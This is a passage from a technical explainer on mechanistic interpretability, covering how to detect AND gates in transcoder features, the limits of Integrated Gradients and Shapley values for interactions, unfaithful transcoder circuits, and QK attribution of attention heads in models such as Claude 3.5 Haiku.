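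The five inputs to a 4-of-5 gate could all be narrow variants of one concept, such as "Texas". The feature would then require strong evidence of Texas, and a researcher who grouped the five inputs into one supernode would see a single necessary input. The two inputs of 0.6 could also be variants of one concept. Researchers therefore need to check that a gate's inputs represent different concepts before concluding that it computes a conjunction of concepts.

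### Minimal sufficient sets

A fuller description of a gate lists its minimal sufficient sets. A set of positive inputs is sufficient if its contributions add up to more than R, so that the feature stays active when all the other positive inputs are removed. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one member makes it insufficient.

A search can list the minimal sets by sorting the positive inputs from largest to smallest and building sets in that order. When a set's total first exceeds R, the search records the set and stops extending it. Every recorded set is minimal because the total was not enough without the last input, which is the smallest, so removing a larger one would also leave too little. The search can also abandon a partial set if adding all the remaining inputs would not bring its total above R.

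For example, let inputs A, B, C and D contribute 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, let E contribute −0.3, and let the threshold be 0.9. Then R is 1.2.

| Set | Total | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.3 | Yes, minimal |
| A, C | 1.1 | No |
| A, C, D | 1.3 | Yes, minimal |
| A, D | 1.0 | No |
| B, C, D | 1.0 | No |

The gate is "A, and either B or both C and D". An input is individually necessary if it belongs to every minimal set, and only A does. The margin test gives the same result, since the pre-activation is 1.5, the margin is 0.6, and only A contributes at least 0.6.

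The list of minimal sets can become very long. A 4-of-5 gate has five, but a 10-of-20 gate has 184,756. For gates like the second, it is shorter to give the threshold and the contributions.

### Gates that did not fire

If the two inputs contribute 0.6 and 0.3 and the threshold is 1.0, the pre-activation is 0.9 and the feature is inactive. The graph then has no node for the feature and no edges to it from its inputs, just as if the inputs had contributed nothing.

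This matters most when the explanation depends on a feature being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe how features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher has to explain why the "can't answer" features were off. Researchers can add inactive features to a graph if they already suspect them, but the dictionary has tens of millions to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for those that are only "one ablation away" from being active.

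The margin also identifies suppressing inputs that keep a feature off, at least for direct effects. An inactive feature has a margin of zero or less, and its shortfall is θ − h. Removing a suppressing input switches the feature on if the size of that input's contribution exceeds the shortfall. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and inputs A, B and C contribute 0.6, 0.6 and −0.3. The shortfall is 0.1, and removing C raises the pre-activation to 1.2, which switches the feature on. The feature therefore computes "A and B and not C".

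If a gate failed because a positive input was missing, ablating suppressors may not activate it, so one needs a second prompt that supplies the input. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examined features active on at least one of the two. It is harder to say how much the missing nodes matter in general. In Li's TopK dictionaries, features that switched on after an ablation made up 33% to 39% of the squared change, though some of them only filled places that other features had left.

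### A candidate gate in addition

In Ameisen and colleagues' study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", some features look like real AND gates. Features for a number ending in 6 and features for a number ending in 9 both feed a group labelled "_6 + _9", which feeds features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths compute the approximate size of the sum, and the paths combine in features for 95.

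A single step can't produce a feature that responds to every sum of 5 and to nothing else. A feature's pre-activation on an addition problem is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant. Its pre-activations on 1+4 and 2+3 therefore have the same total as its pre-activations on 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two both exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must exceed it as well, even though neither sums to 5. So the network needs intermediate features that respond to narrower combinations, such as particular pairs of digits. Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup table features.

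The researchers plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. Each plot fully describes the feature's behaviour on those problems, like a very large truth table. This is much better evidence for a conjunction than a pair of edges, but it doesn't fully settle the mechanism, because changing 59 to 58 removes one digit feature and adds another. A "_6 + _9" feature could be inactive on 36+58 because the 9 is missing or because the 8 suppresses it. The researchers also used the plots to correct some mistakes they had made from ordinary text alone, such as taking a "_6 + _9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5.

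They also set whole groups of features to the negative of their original activations. Doing this to the features for either final digit suppressed the "_6 + _9" group and the features for a sum ending in 5, but left the path for the approximate size mostly intact. With the 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. With the 9 suppressed, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The researchers advise against reading much into these numbers.

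The interventions show that both digits matter, but they can't distinguish an AND from a sum. Negating an input lowers the pre-activation by twice the input's contribution. In the example with contributions of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1, negating one input lowers the pre-activation from 1.2 to 0 and switches the feature off, even though the feature only adds its inputs. Negating one input also switches off the 4-of-5 gate, by lowering its pre-activation from 1.5 to 0.9, although no single input is necessary. Setting the digit features to zero would be a better test, as would comparing their contributions with the margin. Ameisen and colleagues used negative values because zeroing often changes the output too little. They think this is because their features capture the mechanisms incompletely, so a test with zeros might leave part of the real input in place.

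Dunefsky and colleagues found another candidate AND gate in GPT-2 small. Without seeing the text, they traced one feature's inputs to a semicolon, a year, a surname and an opening bracket, and guessed correctly that it fires on semicolons inside citations, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The feature may be a four-input AND, but the evidence doesn't settle it, because the texts that activate a feature most strongly tend to contain all of its inputs, whether it requires them all or just adds them up.

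### The transcoder's gate and the model's

For the replacement model, this information is available even though the graph doesn't display it. The thresholds are stored with the dictionary, and anyone who has the full set of edges can compute every margin by subtraction. Li's results support this. Li's "margin graph" uses the ordinary edges to predict every feature's new pre-activation, including those of inactive features, then reapplies the selection rule. The prediction is exact if the model's layer is linear along the intervention. On one pair of Pythia dictionaries, the median error after zeroing a feature fell from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

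The thresholds belong to the dictionary, and the model may have no such gate. When Li wrote the predicted activations back into the model on a test of subject-verb agreement, the margin graph predicted the model's output less accurately than the ordinary graph, although its feature activations were more accurate. The features that switched on or off produced a larger change than the model itself made. Li tested only one task and one pair of dictionaries, but the result suggests that some of the abruptness comes from the dictionary.

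A transcoder can also learn a gate that has no counterpart in the model at all. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, trains transcoders on a model that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

No input affects any output but its own, so there are no interactions between inputs. On random data, the transcoder finds these same ReLU features. Olah then repeats one data point p, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, so that it makes up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learns an extra feature that adds

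p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. This "datapoint feature" recognises p and reproduces it. To put illustrative numbers in, let λ be 2 and b be 5. On p, each of the three inputs contributes 2, the pre-activation is 6 − 5 = 1, and the output is p, which is correct. The margin is 1, so all three inputs are individually necessary. The margin test has found a genuine three-input AND in the transcoder. In the model, removing the first input changes only the first output.

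Training favours the datapoint feature because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three. Olah finds that such features depend on how often the data point repeats, multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. Real training text contains plenty of repetition, but models trained on it also memorise things, so a datapoint feature may accurately describe what the model does. Looking at the feature alone won't show whether it does.

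One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the model's outputs and its Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. On p, the model's Jacobian is nonzero only on the diagonal, while the datapoint feature makes all three outputs depend on all three inputs. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians removed the datapoint feature in the toy model, though it left some other features slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where many features share the same neurons.

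Cross-layer transcoders have a further way to go wrong, because they can replace a gate with different ones at an earlier layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, demonstrates this on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). As the accompanying post describes, four neurons in the first layer compute the parts of the two XORs, and one neuron in the second layer computes the AND:

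ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

When both XORs are true, the sum in brackets is 2 − 1 = 1, and when only one is true, it is 0. This known AND gate passes the margin test. A per-layer transcoder reproduced it. The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed all the outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its eight working first-layer features each matched one of the four input combinations that make the expression true. These features are four-input ANDs that the network doesn't compute, and the transcoder has no feature for the network's AND of the two XORs.

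The researchers blame the sparsity penalty, which heavily penalizes activating another feature but barely penalizes letting an active one write to more layers. They acknowledge that a lookup table is easy with only 16 possible inputs and may be impossible in a large model. Something similar may happen in practice. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". On these prompts, one feature affected the output only when the starting year ended in 11. This feature looks more like a special-case lookup than the neurons earlier researchers found for the same task do, though it fires more widely in ordinary text.

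Some gates are more likely to belong to the model itself. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for transcoder features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. These "neuron features" made up about half of the feature activity in late layers across 13 open transcoders. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. Other features agreed very little with the Jacobian and were less likely to reappear after retraining from a different random start.

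The arithmetic features do well on this test. In transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B, the features with a strong effect on addition were neuron features, with grid patterns like those of their neurons, and ablating their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. This is a different model from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the result makes it more likely that single units combine pairs of digits. In one Gemma layer, however, neuron features fired only about a third as often as the neurons they matched, so even when a feature matches a neuron, the exact threshold at which the gate opens depends partly on the transcoder.

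One can test whether the model itself has the gate by measuring the second difference in the original MLP. This requires running the MLP on four versions of its input vector: the original, one with the first source's contribution subtracted, one with the second's subtracted, and one with both subtracted. Each output is measured along the target feature's decoder vector. If the second difference is close to zero, the MLP is adding the two inputs in that direction, even if the transcoder's threshold implies a gate.

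## How first-order scores divide the credit for an AND

The edges of an attribution graph are one kind of first-order score. Other first-order scores measure a source's effect on the target's output, including the effect of the target's threshold. Some of these reveal an AND gate that the edges don't show, but Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, the two with the strongest mathematical justification, do not.

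### Five scores on three gates

The AND gate ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the OR gate min(1, x1 + x2) and the average (x1 + x2)/2 all equal 0 at the baseline (0,0) and 1 at the input (1,1), so the change to explain is 1 in each case. The two inputs play identical roles in each function, so one score describes both.

| Score of each input | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Denoising | 0 | 1 | ½ |
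| Gradient × input | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Noising, f(1,1) − f(0,1), takes the AND from 1 to 0, leaves the OR at 1 and lowers the average to ½.

Denoising, f(1,0) − f(0,0), does nothing for the AND, switches the OR fully on and raises the average to ½.

Gradient × input multiplies an input's value by the slope of the output at (1,1), where the inputs sum to 2. For any sum above 1, the AND has a slope of 1, while the OR has levelled off and has a slope of 0. The average has a slope of ½ everywhere.

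Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here the line passes through the points (α, α), where the inputs sum to 2α. The slope of the AND is 0 until α reaches ½ and 1 afterwards, while the slope of the OR is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so both slopes average to ½.

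The Shapley value adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that an input makes when it arrives. With two inputs, the one that arrives first makes the denoising change and the one that arrives second makes the noising change, so

Shapley value = ½ × (noising + denoising)

Averaging the noising and denoising effects gives ½ for all three gates. This discards the difference between the two effects, which is the interaction. The interaction is +1 for the AND, −1 for the OR and 0 for the averaging gate.

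Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are both complete, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output from baseline to input. Both also give equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Any method with these two properties must give each of the two inputs a score of 1/2 when the output changes by 1, so it cannot distinguish an AND from an OR. Noising scores can distinguish the two gates because they are not complete, adding up to 2 for the AND and 0 for the OR.

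Completeness became popular partly because of the zeros in the OR column. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this OR gate to show that removing inputs one at a time and taking gradients can both give zero to inputs that matter. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's value with its value on a reference input and divides the whole difference among the inputs. This gives the OR's inputs nonzero scores, but they are the same scores that an AND's inputs get.

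First-order scores agree on a linear step. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) shows that removing inputs one at a time, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all produce exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline. The step into a feature's pre-activation is linear in this way, so its edges are correct by any of these standards. The scores diverge only once the threshold is applied.

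### When the inputs are unequal

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree in the table, but they often disagree about an AND whose inputs differ in size. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), which is an AND on 0/1 inputs, at the point (1,3). Integrated Gradients gives x1 the full score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, because x1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from zero. The Shapley value gives each input ½, because it averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be raised from zero, and the minimum changes only when the second input is raised. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

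Shrikumar and colleagues consider the one-sided answer misleading. They tested the problem on a trained network, using generated DNA sequences that contained one, both or neither of two short patterns. One of the network's tasks was to detect sequences with both. On that task, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and the simpler version of DeepLIFT sometimes missed the relevance of one pattern. The version of DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately, and splits the minimum evenly, corrected this.

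The same thing can happen in a transcoder. Suppose a ReLU feature with a bias of −1.0 receives contributions of 0.9 and 0.2 from two inputs. Its activation is 0.1, and removing either input would reduce it to 0. The Shapley value gives each input 0.05. Integrated Gradients divides the 0.1 in proportion to the contributions, into 0.082 and 0.018, so anyone who keeps only the largest scores will again drop a necessary input.

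Integrated Gradients also depends on the function's values between 0 and 1, which a truth table doesn't specify. The products x1x2 and x1²x2 both compute AND on 0/1 inputs, but at (1,1) the first gives scores of ½ and ½, while the second gives ⅔ and ⅓. For max(x1, x2), which computes OR on 0/1 inputs, the scores at (1,1) don't exist, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. The path from the baseline lies entirely on the line x1 = x2, where the function isn't differentiable.

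The proof that Integrated Gradients is complete requires a continuous function, so it does not cover JumpReLU features, which jump at their threshold. If two inputs contribute 0.6 each and the threshold is 1.0, the slope is 0 for the first five sixths of the integration path and 1 for the rest, so each input scores 0.1. The scores total 0.2, but the activation is 1.2. The missing 1.0 is the size of the jump, which is left out when the slopes are integrated. The Shapley value compares outputs instead of slopes, so it includes the jump and gives each input 0.6.

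The drawback of the Shapley value is the amount of computation it requires. According to *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022), the values for d inputs depend on d × 2^(d−1) differences, which is more than ten million for 20 inputs. Integrated Gradients takes 20 to 300 calls to the network, according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

### Necessary and sufficient

Noising and denoising avoid the problem because they measure different things. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. An input to the AND is necessary but not sufficient, an input to the OR is sufficient but not necessary, and an input to the average is partly necessary and partly sufficient. *Navigating by Old Maps* bases its labels on this distinction.

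Heimersheim and Nanda expect ANDs where components work in series, such as when an attention head depends on an earlier one, and ORs where components work in parallel, such as with backup heads. Noising is better for finding ANDs, and denoising is better for finding ORs.

Denoising a late component can also restore more than that component, because its value already reflects normal versions of everything before it. In their invented "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, restoring two paths is enough to recover the behaviour: from "Nobel" to the attention head, and from "Peace" to the neuron. Keeping the behaviour intact while noising everything else requires leaving a third path untouched as well, from the head to the neuron. So a successful denoising experiment may identify only a cross-section of the circuit.

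### Fair shares and false mechanisms

A score of ½ may not misassign any credit. If a bank vault needs two keys, each keyholder has an equal claim to the credit for opening it. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou et al., 2023) treats attribution as this sort of division, and shows that fourteen methods all compute a weighted sum of each input's separate effect and its interactions with other inputs, differing only in the weights.

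Their example is an image classifier whose score for "study room" is

3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book

where each object is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three present, the output is 5. Removing objects one at a time gives scores of 5 for the book and 2 each for the desk and lamp, a total of 9, because the interaction counts three times. The Shapley values are 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔, which total 5.

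Deng and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it assigns each input's separate effect entirely to that input, divides each interaction only among the inputs that take part in it, and gives those inputs shares that add up to the whole interaction. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients meet all three requirements.

This is a reasonable standard for dividing credit, but the resulting scores don't accurately describe the mechanism. Adding the desk to a picture raises the output by 2 if the lamp and book are there and by 0 otherwise, never by ⅔. Likewise, an input to the AND gate adds 0 or 1, never ½, whereas an input to the average always adds ½. A researcher who reads the score as "this input supplies half of the output" would be right about the average, but would wrongly predict that the AND keeps half its output when one input is missing, when in fact the output falls to 0.

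In the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly distinguish attribution, which decomposes one prediction, from a causal effect, which is how the prediction would change under an intervention. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting scores is correct usually means asking which properties one prefers. But anyone trying to find a gate can determine the correct answer from the gate's four outputs.

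### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a stronger limit on complete scores. They consider someone who wants to know how a model's output changes as one input moves a little way from its present value, for instance whether a higher income would improve the chance of a loan. The theorem has these conditions:

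- The score is complete. It is also linear in the sense that, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input gets the score that its own function would give it.
- The input varies continuously, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

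Under these conditions, no rule based on the score alone can reliably distinguish two local behaviours. In the worst case over models, any such rule's rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

A function f of one input shows why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness makes the score f(1) − f(0). Suppose f rises steadily near 1 and f(1) = 1. The score is 1 if f(0) = 0 and −2 if f(0) = 3, even though f behaves the same way near 1 in both cases. Changing f far from the input can therefore produce any score, and the same is true if f falls near 1.

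The theorem doesn't prove that interactions make attribution fail, since its counterexample needs only one input, and it doesn't cover inputs that are simply on or off. But similar mistakes occur with logic gates. Bilodeau and colleagues stress that a score of zero doesn't mean the output is insensitive to an input, and they criticise a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as insensitivity. For example, XOR outputs 0 at both (0,0) and (1,1), so a complete and symmetric score gives both inputs 0, although changing either one alone flips the output.

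A worst-case theorem might have little bearing on the networks people train in practice, so they also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP, a widely used implementation of Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of them. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. These tests used pixels and table columns, so they are only indirect evidence about features inside a language model.

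They recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model. In one of their examples, testing whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs takes about 20,000 evaluations. For a gate with two on/off inputs, the same approach takes four.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible functions to a less complex set. A gradient is uninformative if we know only that the function is differentiable, but becomes informative if we also know that its slopes and curvature are small. Similarly, a score of ½ tells us exactly what an input does if we already know that the step is a sum, but here we don't know whether it is.

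### The case for Integrated Gradients

Apollo Research's *Interpretability* defends Integrated Gradients as a "decent" measure of how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. It argues that only Integrated Gradients meets five requirements. Two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores, the scores should be complete, and an input that the function ignores should score zero. The scores for a weighted sum of functions should be the weighted sum of their scores. Finally, if one coordinate axis points along the activation vector, that axis should get all the credit.

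The proof needs a repair because it relies on an older result that every method with the first four properties is an average over paths from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report counterexamples to the version of that result used for neural networks. They add the condition that no input gets a negative score if the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input. They also prove that several other sets of axioms each single out Integrated Gradients. The case for the fifth property is strongest for raw activations, which have no natural axes. A sparse dictionary supplies axes, so it is less clear why scores for its features should satisfy the fifth property.

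The post acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose the baseline. One commenter, who claims no great confidence, sees no reason to care about the slope at the baseline and doubts that any sensible method can be complete. A reply defends completeness as a way to keep scores on a common scale, without which they would hardly be attributions. For the AND gate, the sceptic has the stronger argument, because completeness requires the scores to total 1, which rules out the informative answers of 1 and 1 or 0 and 0.

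Another commenter asks why one shouldn't simply ablate, since that is faster for a single connection. But measuring how every connection between two layers of d features affects the final output takes about d² ablation runs, while Integrated Gradients takes about d runs multiplied by the number of steps along the line. With 1,000 features and 20 steps, that is a million runs against 20,000. Apollo Research also only wanted to find groups of strongly connected features. According to the discussion, the score was meant to show whether a connection is "strong" or "weak", not what it computes.

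## Attention scores as products of query and key features

Attention, like thresholds, creates interactions in a transformer. An attention head computes its scores by multiplying query features of the current position by key features of the position it attends to, so neither affects the score without the other. An attribution graph with frozen attention leaves this multiplication out.

### The score and its expansion

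An attention head computes two vectors at each position, a query W_Q x and a key W_K x, where x is the residual stream at that position. The score for a pair of positions is the dot product of one position's query and the other's key:

score(q,k) = x_qᵀ W x_k, where W = W_QᵀW_K

The softmax function then turns the scores for one query into the attention weights, which sum to 1:

weight(q,k) = exp(score(q,k)) / Σ_j exp(score(q,j))

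The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in x_q when x_k is fixed, and linear in x_k when x_q is fixed. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used this to write the score as a sum over pairs of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, built a method on it that they call QK attribution. They start from a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream, which gives

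x_q = Σ_i a_i d_i + b + e_q

x_k = Σ_j c_j d_j + b + e_k

Here a_i and c_j are the feature activations at the two positions, the d's are decoder vectors, b is the autoencoder's bias, and e_q and e_k are its errors. Multiplying out gives nine kinds of term, which add up to the score exactly:

| | Key features | Key bias | Key error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query features | Σ a_i c_j (d_iᵀ W d_j) | Σ a_i (d_iᵀ W b) | Σ a_i (d_iᵀ W e_k) |
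| Query bias | Σ c_j (bᵀ W d_j) | bᵀ W b | bᵀ W e_k |
| Query error | Σ c_j (e_qᵀ W d_j) | e_qᵀ W b | e_qᵀ W e_k |

Suppose a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3, and d_iᵀ W d_j is 0.5. Their term in the score is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. Suppose the term for the query bias and the key feature is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, and all other terms are zero. The score is then 3.6 with both features, 0.6 with only the key feature, and 0 with only the query feature or neither. The second difference is 3.6 − 0.6 − 0 + 0 = 3, which equals the pair's term.

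This holds for any two features at different positions, with zero as the baseline and the normalisation held fixed. Two query features never interact in the score, nor do two key features, and there are no three-way interactions, so the feature-pair terms are the score's only interactions. A term that pairs a feature with a bias is an effect of that feature alone, and such terms sometimes dominate. Ge and colleagues describe a head in GPT-2 small that attends to square brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because of a bias, so the key feature matters on its own.

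### What frozen attention leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong direct edge from the "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to the output. The edge is correct, but it shows only that the model copied the name from the position it attended to, not why it attended there.

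The same problem arises with a multiple-choice prompt that asks what year World War II ended, offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and stops just before the letter of the answer. The graph has an edge from the "B" features on the option's label to the output "B", but it doesn't show how the model chose B over A and C. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues point out in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic, that all of the interesting logic is in that choice.

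An attention head passes on the content at the attended position multiplied by an attention weight. If the weight is frozen, only the content gets an edge in the graph. Kamath and colleagues say this makes the graph useless for many prompts.

### From edges to heads to feature pairs

QK attribution explains a head's score, but a model has many heads, and most of them have nothing to do with a given edge. Kamath and colleagues therefore work out which heads carried the edge before they explain any scores:

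1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer.
2. Compute the edges between features in adjacent layers. Each edge is the sum of a part that goes through attention, a part that goes through the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream.
3. Split the attention part by head. The share of each head is its head loading.
4. For the heads with the largest loadings, expand the score for that pair of positions and sort the terms by size.

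The loading of head h on an edge from source s to target t is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × weight_h(p_t, p_s)

where a_s and a_t are the two activations, v_s and v_t are the decoder vectors, O_h V_h is the linear transformation that the head applies to what it carries, and the last factor is the attention from the target's position to the source's. Unlike an edge in a transcoder graph, this formula uses the target's decoder vector. A transcoder's encoder is part of the replacement model, but Kamath and colleagues treat an autoencoder's encoder as only a tool for inferring activations.

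The second step uses adjacent layers because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. With five attention layers of 12 heads each, a route can pass through one head or bypass them all at each layer, which gives 13⁵ = 371,293 routes before counting the positions each route could visit. Cross-layer transcoders still have this problem, but placing features at every layer removes it because each edge then passes through at most one attention layer. Several heads in that layer can still share an edge.

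Kamath and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of routes with sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs and with "multi-token transcoders", which replace attention layers with features that weighted combinations of heads carry between positions. With both methods, errors built up across layers, and error nodes dominated the attributions.

This choice recovers the products in attention, but attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear. They are gradients, so they may be hard to interpret or may apply only to the prompt at hand. A transcoder would represent a gate as a feature with a known threshold. Here the gate is somewhere inside the MLP, and the gradient gives only its slope at one point.

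### Testing the pairs

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their scores combine two heuristics, which are to attend to any name and to attend to the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues took the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token only where those heads compute their scores, leaving the content available for copying unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

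The "Sally" token gets its feature for an aunt's name from another set of heads. These attend from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt", mostly because "first name" features on the query side interact with "title preceding name" features on the key side. Ge and colleagues had found the same two-step arrangement in GPT-2 small, on a prompt that repeats the word "WebM". A "Web" feature on the second "Web" interacts with a "preceded by Web" feature on the first "M", and the head copies the "M".

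The antonym example uses the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", which Haiku completes with "grand". The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features, and the researchers had guessed that some heads invert meanings. Kamath and colleagues found a limited group of heads that carry these edges. Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

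Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, studied the English version in a GPT-2 that they had retrained to keep only 0.22% of its attention connections, with almost no loss in prediction quality. Five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary GPT-2. They consider their results consistent with those for Haiku, though in their model, features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys and features for bracketed text drove the queries. After the retraining, attributing one graph's edges to heads took minutes instead of hours. However, a circuit in the retrained model may not be the one the original model used.

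In the multiple-choice case, the key side has a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. It interacts with the query bias and with a query feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and do so more strongly when the model is about to answer such a question. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on B's tokens, first alone and then while adding the same features to the tokens of A or C. They report that the changes in the model's answer supported the mechanism. They could not explain how the "correct answer" feature arises, because error nodes obscured its inputs from other tokens.

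These experiments change one side of the score at a time, so they show that the query feature or the key feature matters. The two features must interact in the score because it multiplies them, but finding out whether the model's answer needs both would require testing all four combinations, with each feature either intact or changed. In the induction and antonym tests, the effects appeared when the researchers steered features to negative values, which, as in the addition study, is a harsher change than removing them.

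The clearest case for looking at pairs of features is a prompt that asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", but answers "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". In both cases, strong edges run from features on "banana" to the features behind the answer. These input features differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the opposite answers. Different heads carry the edges in each case. In "concordance heads", pairing yellow with banana raises the attention score and pairing red with banana lowers it, while "discordance heads" have the opposite signs. Raising one "red" feature and lowering one "yellow" feature on the query side was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, where a feature for numbers five apart interacts with the "5".

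### Several pairs at once

When the aunt's name is Mary Sue and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", two kinds of feature pair contribute to the attention on "Sue". One pairs "Mary" on the query side with "token after Mary" on the key side, and the other pairs "name of aunt/uncle" features on both sides. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak. The table of pair terms therefore has a rank of at least 2, so no single pair of combined query and key features can reproduce it. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture dramatically oversimplified.

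Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found parallel mechanisms without a dictionary. For prompts that list which object is in which box, they compared queries and keys that match on a chosen property with those that don't, and used the difference to find a small subspace for that property. Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B locate the right box by both the order of the objects and the object's identity. Swapping one of these components between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The method left part of the score unexplained, and it works only for properties the researcher chooses in advance.

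Parallel pairs add in the score, but they needn't add in the attention weight. Suppose ten other positions have scores of 0 and each of two pairs adds 4 to the score of the position of interest:

| Pairs present | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |
| Either one | 4 | 0.85 |
| Both | 8 | 1.00 |

The second difference is 0 in the score and −0.60 in the weight. Each pair is an AND of a query feature and a key feature, and the softmax combines the two pairs into something close to an OR. Removing one pair would therefore change the weight little, even though it contributes half of the score.

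### Competition between positions

The weight on one position also depends on the scores of all the others. *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, a method from March 2026 that passes attributions back through attention, writes out the derivative:

∂weight_k / ∂score_j = weight_j (δ_jk − weight_k)

where δ_jk is 1 if j and k are the same position and 0 otherwise. Raising the score at j therefore raises the weight at j and lowers the weight everywhere else. In the example above, a small change to the position's own score has about forty times as much effect at a score of 4 as at a score of 8, so terms of equal size can differ greatly in importance.

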